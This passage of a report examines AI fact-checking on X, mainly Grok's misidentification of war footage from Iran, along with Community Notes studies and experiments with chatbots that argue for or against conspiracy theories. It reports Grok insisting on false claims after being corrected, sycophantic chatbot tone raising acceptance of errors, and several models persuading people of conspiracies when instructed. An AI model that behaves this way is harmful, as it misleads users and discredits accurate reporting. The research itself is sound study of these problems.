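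*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) traces what Grok told people about one video of the damaged school in Minab, Iran. Grok first placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, where the Taliban attacked a school in 2014. A user asked for proof, and Grok linked to an NBC report from 2014 whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok answered that the details "all match exactly" and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school." It told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later told some that it did come from Minab. Grok gave all these answers within about a day. By then, a reporter, Nilo Tabrizy, had matched the building to its exact coordinates.

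Grok's eventual correct answer helped only people who asked late or asked again. Someone who got the Peshawar answer and moved on had no particular reason to ask again. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE had published a genuine image of the destruction and was accused of using an old one. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes RTVE's fact-checkers, who wrote that Grok held to its mistake "for hours" and called the media reports a hoax.

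Grok made other errors about the war besides those about the school. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) lists a photograph of graves dug for the victims, which Grok placed in Jakarta, and an old video of an Israeli strike in Gaza, which it described as recent footage from Tehran. RTÉ describes a real video of fire running along drainage channels in Tehran, which Grok identified as a California wildfire from 2017. Users attached corrective Community Notes to Grok's reply, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then publicly told Grok to revise its answer to match. Grok still repeated that the clip was from California.

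The effect of these errors on public opinion is harder to establish. The documented harms are false answers to people who asked in good faith, accusations against news organisations that had reported correctly, and lost working time. An article reposted by longform.social about Gemini and Grok both misidentifying the photograph of the graves cites experts who say such errors waste investigators' time. The feared harm is that people will deny real atrocities. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) warn in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war "trade documented reality for permanent doubt".

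Denials of the Minab strike did circulate. On 4 March, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle rebutted a viral post that placed the school video in Peshawar, as Grok had. But Grok may have picked up the claim from X as well as spreading it there. RTÉ cites the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, which found that Grok's answers appeared to reflect misinformation already on the platform. Nobody has established how many people denied the strike because of Grok and how many would have denied it anyway.

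An episode from the previous year's war suggests that Grok's replies reach far fewer people than the material they judge. According to a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), an AI-made video of a bombed airport received almost 7 million views, and hundreds of users asked Grok about it. Its answers sometimes changed from one minute to the next. If Grok posted 500 replies and each got 44 views, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, the replies had 22,000 views in total, about 0.3% of the video's. On those numbers, Grok did little to spread the fake, and the greater harm was the missed chance to correct it for people who had doubts.

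### Whether false beliefs change what people do

In all these cases, the only actions shown to result from a wrong verdict were public statements, in which people reposted a claim, accused someone or demanded a label. In July 2025, Grok told users that a news photograph of a girl in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and RTÉ reports that users then called for the authentic picture to be flagged as misinformation. Such accusations harm the people accused, as Aymeric Caron's case showed. They are also easy to document because they happen in public, whereas a voter who stays at home because of a wrong verdict leaves no record of the reason.

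The evidence is firmer where people use an AI system's answer directly in a decision. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues cite Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information that its chatbot had given a customer. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had made up. In a shopping experiment that the review also covers, people chose cars with the help of an AI search tool that was occasionally wrong. They enjoyed using it more than ordinary search, even when it led them to worse choices.

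A verdict on a news story seldom affects a decision so directly. Even a changed belief may leave a person's vote, spending and opinions where they were, and in Velez's experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political attitudes. If one in a thousand of the people who still believed the ballot error after its correction had stayed home because of it, about 140 votes would have been lost across nine states, under the earlier assumptions. That would be negligible in a presidential election unless the margin was tiny, though each of those people would have lost their vote because of a false answer.

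There is good evidence that wrong verdicts change what people say, but little that they change what people do about public affairs. Researchers can rarely link one person's behaviour to one answer on a screen, so the shortage of evidence does not show that the effect is zero.

### Checking a chatbot with itself

People usually find out that a source is wrong by checking it against another. This doesn't work when they check a claim by asking the source that made it, as one user did when they asked Grok to prove its claim about Peshawar.

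Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how people check a chatbot's answers when they can also use other sources. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button to search Google or use any other site, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

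Eighty-two participants visited at least one website that was not an AI tool for each of the six questions, while another 63 never visited one. People's habits explained this difference much better than the questions did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so this kind of checking catches errors only by chance.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to take their questions back to the chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere. By the study's estimates, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average had 2.7 times the odds of sending the chatbot another message, compared with a participant of average trust, but only 0.31 times the odds of opening another AI source and 0.07 times the odds of opening an ordinary website. The more trusting participant also had about twice the odds of agreeing with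 the chatbot when it was wrong.

Participants who sent the chatbot more messages were slightly more accurate overall, as were those who consulted other AI sources. Visits to ordinary websites made no measurable difference. But on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, none of the three had a significant effect. Other AI sources helped mainly by confirming answers that were already right.

The experiment may make web search look worse than it is, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results.

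A chatbot's manner also affects whether people accept its wrong answers. Participants whose version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer as those given a neutral version with the same facts and links.

Rewording a question can change the verdict even when the evidence stays the same. ASL19 describes an apparently AI-made video of missiles raining down. When asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the digital literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses partly from the words of the question rather than examining a picture as a human investigator would. He advises people to ask only about what is visible, such as text or number plates, and to avoid asking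 "Is this real?", although that is roughly what most people who tag Grok want to know.

Errors can also feed back into the material that a system reads. Grok took the wrong date for the Boston video from a bot's draft note on X, and people then posted screenshots of Grok's answer next to the note, as if two sources agreed. Anyone who then searched X would have found many posts that seemed to confirm the date but all relied on that draft.

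### Where the corrections come from

In the Boston case, the loop ended when BBC Verify, which was outside it, published new evidence. BBC Verify searched for earlier copies of several frames, found none from before the protest, and compared the signs, tents and stage with local television pictures. Grok could not have read the result until a journalist had done that work. Full Fact's trial fits this account, with 33 major errors before its articles appeared and six after.

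The clearest figures on this dependence come from Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service run by ASL19. Between 28 February and 8 April 2026, it published 92 fact-checks and investigations about the war. In a separate analysis, ASL19 counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh. It found three mentions on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Almost two-thirds of the mentions came in the first two days, when users had the most questions and the fewest reliable reports.

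Many of these replies were about the Minab school. On the same days, some users got answers from Grok that the video came from Peshawar or Kabul, while others got answers, based on Factnameh's work, that it was genuine. Grok had access to the evidence but did not use it in every answer.

A mention does not prove that an answer was right, and ASL19 was counting references to its own service. The mentions of Factnameh also equal less than 0.2% of the about 324,000 English-language fact-checking requests that users would have made to Grok in those 40 days at the early 2026 rate. Other fact-checkers and news organisations supplied evidence too. The count does show that Grok drew on a small newsroom's work within hours and passed its findings to people who could not have read them in Persian.

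Some fact-checkers make their work unavailable to AI systems, often without meaning to. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. It recommends that organisations check their settings and use ClaimReview, a standard format that lets software identify the claim an article examines and the verdict. Both steps take little work compared with producing the fact-checks.

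Platforms have cut back on professional fact-checking. In 2022, after Musk bought the company, X laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave up professional fact-checking in the United States and created its own community notes programme. CJR treats this as part of a wider shift towards checks by users. But users and bots who write notes often need a published article to cite. DiResta's note-writing bot, for instance, had to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish whenever government websites blocked it.

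Cuts to fact-checking could make AI verdicts less accurate even if the AI systems themselves do not change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is wrong about 5% of claims that have a published fact-check and 25% of claims that do not, and that 40% of the claims people ask about have one. Its overall error rate is 17%. If cuts halve the share of claims that have a fact-check, the error rate rises to 21%. No study has yet measured whether AI verdicts became less accurate after Meta's decision. Other newsrooms may fill part of the gap, and better search may find evidence that older systems missed.

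Losing fact-checks could delay the correction of wrong verdicts. If one large newspaper drops a fact-check about a famous politician, another will probably publish something similar, so the correction comes only a little later. But for claims that few people are equipped to examine, the correction may never come. Factnameh is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, and if it closed, Grok would lose a service it cited 147 times on the first day of the war.

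## How AI verdicts compare with the alternatives

An AI system that judges truth can be high-stakes and still leave people better off. A town's water supply is high-stakes because contamination could make thousands of people ill, but the town is still better off with it. The stakes depend on how much worse the outcome is when a system works badly than when it works well, while the benefit depends on how the system as it is compares with what people would otherwise use. For most claims online, the alternative is a slow human check or no check at all.

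### What people get without an AI verdict

Professional fact-checks usually arrive late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research on the 2022 US midterm elections, when the median fact-check appeared four days after a misleading story began to circulate. Community Notes are faster, but only about 9% of proposed notes become visible, and those appear on average 26 hours after the post.

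Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts users asked Grok about in early 2026 still had no Community Note seven months later, not even a hidden draft. Grok typically answered within a minute. According to Indicator, 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and the number mostly fell in 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been declining since May 2024, which may further discourage people from writing them.

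Compared with no check, even a fairly inaccurate system can help. In experiments by He and colleagues, a chatbot needed to be right only about half the time to improve trust in true headlines on average, and less often for false ones. Grok's accuracy, roughly estimated at 68% from later data by Renault and colleagues, is above both thresholds. But this comparison covers only average belief and leaves out panics, accusations and close elections, where a few wrong verdicts can do most of the harm.

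### A field test on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human fact-checking by running their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a note was warranted and wrote it. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts had both kinds. The comparison uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 Community Notes contributors.

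On the simplest measure, the bot did worse than people, as X displayed 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of theirs. However, the bot could write a note on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write one at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes therefore received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for the bot's.

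The number of ratings matters because X's formula treats every note as if it began with about nine ratings of zero. If r is a note's average rating after adjustment for each rater's generosity and slant, and k is the number of ratings, Laprevotte shows that the note reaches the display threshold only if

r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

By this formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an adjusted average of 0.56, while one with 51 needs 0.47. Two equally good notes can therefore get different results because one appeared later.

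To address this, Li and Bakker first compared individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

AI notes had a small advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject that chatbots often get wrong.

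### Seven months of AI notes

A larger study seems more favourable to AI. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a final status, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones.

These figures are not directly comparable. Every AI note called its post misleading, because the interface for AI writers allows no other verdict. Only 82.4% of human notes did so, and X never displays the rest. Counting only the human notes that X could have displayed raises their rate from 8.9% to about 11%. The figures for final status have the same flaw, since under its rules X can reject a note that confirms a post but can't approve it.

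The choice of posts may explain much of the remaining gap. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, where a note is more likely to be displayed. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, 18.0% of the notes people wrote were displayed, the same rate as for the AI accounts in R Street's data. R Street's results show that AI can write many notes that raters accept, but are weak evidence that it writes better notes than people do.

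Both studies found that AI writers correct posts that don't need it. In R Street's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes included the reason "note not needed". Some of these notes were accurate but fact-checked a joke. The interface probably isn't the only cause, because a bot can decline to write a note. Li and Bakker's bot rejected 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and it still drew this complaint more often than human authors.

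### Why helpful does not mean accurate

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends only partly on whether it is true. They can reject an accurate note as unnecessary or approve a false one that sounds plausible. R Street assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half, which is hardly enough time to trace a video to its source.

Raters credited notes by Li and Bakker's bot with good sources more often than they did human notes, and called them biased less often. But raters called the note incorrect in about the same share of critical ratings for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%). The bot's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from sourcing and tone.

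Miller and colleagues cite a study of Community Notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which medical reviewers judged 97% of the notes examined entirely accurate. But *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used language models to evaluate health notes that raters had found helpful, and 14.0% failed on correctness. Some made claims that their sources did not support, while others misread a source or drew too broad a conclusion. The models may have wrongly failed some of these notes.

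Ratings may also steer writers towards claims that are easy to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters were more likely to say that a note about it missed key points, but no more likely to call the note incorrect. An honest but incomplete note on a hard claim can therefore get worse ratings than a complete note on an easy one.

This matters more when a company trains its system on the ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, X used past helpfulness ratings to train both the model that drafts its AI notes and the one that screens them. If raters consistently favour fluent notes with weak support, this training will produce more of them, and further training on the same ratings won't fix the problem. X has one check that comes closer to measuring accuracy. For posts with pictures or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with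 screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that footage is old, the source must contain that footage. A check like this might have stopped the draft about the Boston protest, because none of its links supported the claim about the video.

### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure both the benefit of an AI system and the harm it could do. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory and address that evidence. The others talked to it about something else.

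On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more in a repeat of the experiment. The reduction was about a fifth of the original belief and had not faded two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to another group of long-established theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

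Old theories are a favourable case, because people have had decades to collect evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In each case, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. A list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. The evidence for lasting effects was mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life, but the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

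The same method can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had almost the same effects.

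In this experiment, a debunking chatbot reduced belief by about 12 points. The stakes were higher than that, because belief differed by about 26 points between a chatbot with good instructions and one with bad instructions. Participants also found the misleading chatbot's arguments stronger and came away trusting AI more, so a dishonest operator would not necessarily lose users.

Three of the results limit the danger:

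- **Correction worked.** After the misleading conversation, a second chatbot rebutted its false claims, and belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the first chatbot had misled them. A user of a real chatbot would rarely get either.
- **An instruction to use only accurate arguments helped.** It cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. The remaining rise came partly from true facts that the chatbot had selected to mislead.
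- **People were more careful in public.** Debunking reduced the share of participants willing to post in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by 4 to 9 points with three of the four models tested, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With the fourth, GPT-5.2, the share fell by 21 points.

The effect also depended on the model. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most had not done so at the time.

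### Designs that would lower the stakes

Developers and platforms could keep AI verdicts and still reduce the damage from wrong ones.

| Design | How it lowers the stakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters decide what to display | Stops some errors before most readers see them | Delay and volunteers' time |
| Evidence alongside the verdict | Helps readers reject wrong verdicts | Readers' time |
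| Labels on true claims as well as false ones | Makes a missing label less persuasive | False reassurance when a label is wrong |
| "Unsure" answers | Withholds the verdicts most likely to be wrong | No verdict on claims that people want checked |
| Several independent systems | Prevents one error from reaching everyone | Conflicting answers and higher running costs |

Community Notes already relies on human review, and raters reject or ignore most AI notes. But human review is slow. R Street found that notes that reach a final status take a median of about six hours to get there. Volunteers also could not review everything. A note needs about ten ratings before X displays it, so reviewing all of Grok's roughly 8,100 daily fact-checking requests would take at least 81,000 ratings a day, which is nearly half of all the ratings that contributors gave during R Street's study.

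A better rule could make more use of existing ratings. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already displayed. One measure is how many raters on each political side have judged the note. In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule would have displayed 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed, typically 0.9 hours sooner, along with 35,945 others. Raters found these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule would have displayed. But the rule inherits X's standard, so it would also display helpful-sounding errors sooner.

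People can also improve a note instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In X's Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft and revises it after contributors comment. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines these notes on 10,600 posts. Feedback made them more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few contributors took part.

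Readers can't check evidence that a verdict doesn't identify. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Adding more links would be easy, but the experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that readers benefit most when the documents are open beside the verdict.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that combines AI checks with the data behind an article. The 22 people who tried it often used charts to test the AI's conclusions, and they trusted it less when its answers were inconsistent. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of how people check than of how many errors they catch. The method also needs a published data set, which a caption on a war video doesn't have. Evidence does not protect readers from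 a system that misleads them with selectively chosen true facts.

**Labels on true claims.** In the sharing experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling true stories as well as false ones removed the implied truth effect. Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than with refutations. X sidelined confirming notes in 2022 because of complaints that they were unnecessary, but that complaint appeared in only 11.2% of that year's "not helpful" ratings of such notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. The main risk is that a false claim could be labelled "true", which would explicitly endorse it, whereas a missing label only leaves readers to guess.

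**"Unsure" answers.** Li and Bakker's bot declined to write on 6.9% of posts because it had too little evidence. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the questioned posts it answered. Suppose a system misjudges 10% of ordinary claims and 40% of claims about breaking news, and breaking news makes up a fifth of all claims. If the system answers everything, 16% of its verdicts are wrong. If it declines to judge breaking news, the figure falls to 10%, but people get no verdict when they have the fewest other sources.

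The wording of such an answer may matter a great deal. A bare "unsure" raised belief in false headlines in the 2023 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. The chatbot that discussed the Trump shooting also had little evidence, but it explained what nobody knew yet and why missing evidence is not a sign of a plot. Belief in the conspiracy fell after these conversations, but they used other arguments too, so the experiment does not show how much the explanation contributed.

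Consulting a second AI chatbot protects readers less than they might expect, because AI models often make the same mistakes. It may protect them better against deliberate manipulation, since an owner who slants one system does not control the others. GPT-5.2's refusals also show that models can respond very differently to the same bad instruction.

People and AI systems may judge posts more independently of each other than two chatbots would. They often choose different posts. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, only about 28% of posts with a visible note had proposals from both people and AI. They also use different sources. In Li and Bakker's data, AI notes relied more on news organisations such as Reuters, while human notes linked to other posts on X more than four times as often as AI notes did. But the two are not fully independent, because 2.6% of the human notes cited Grok.
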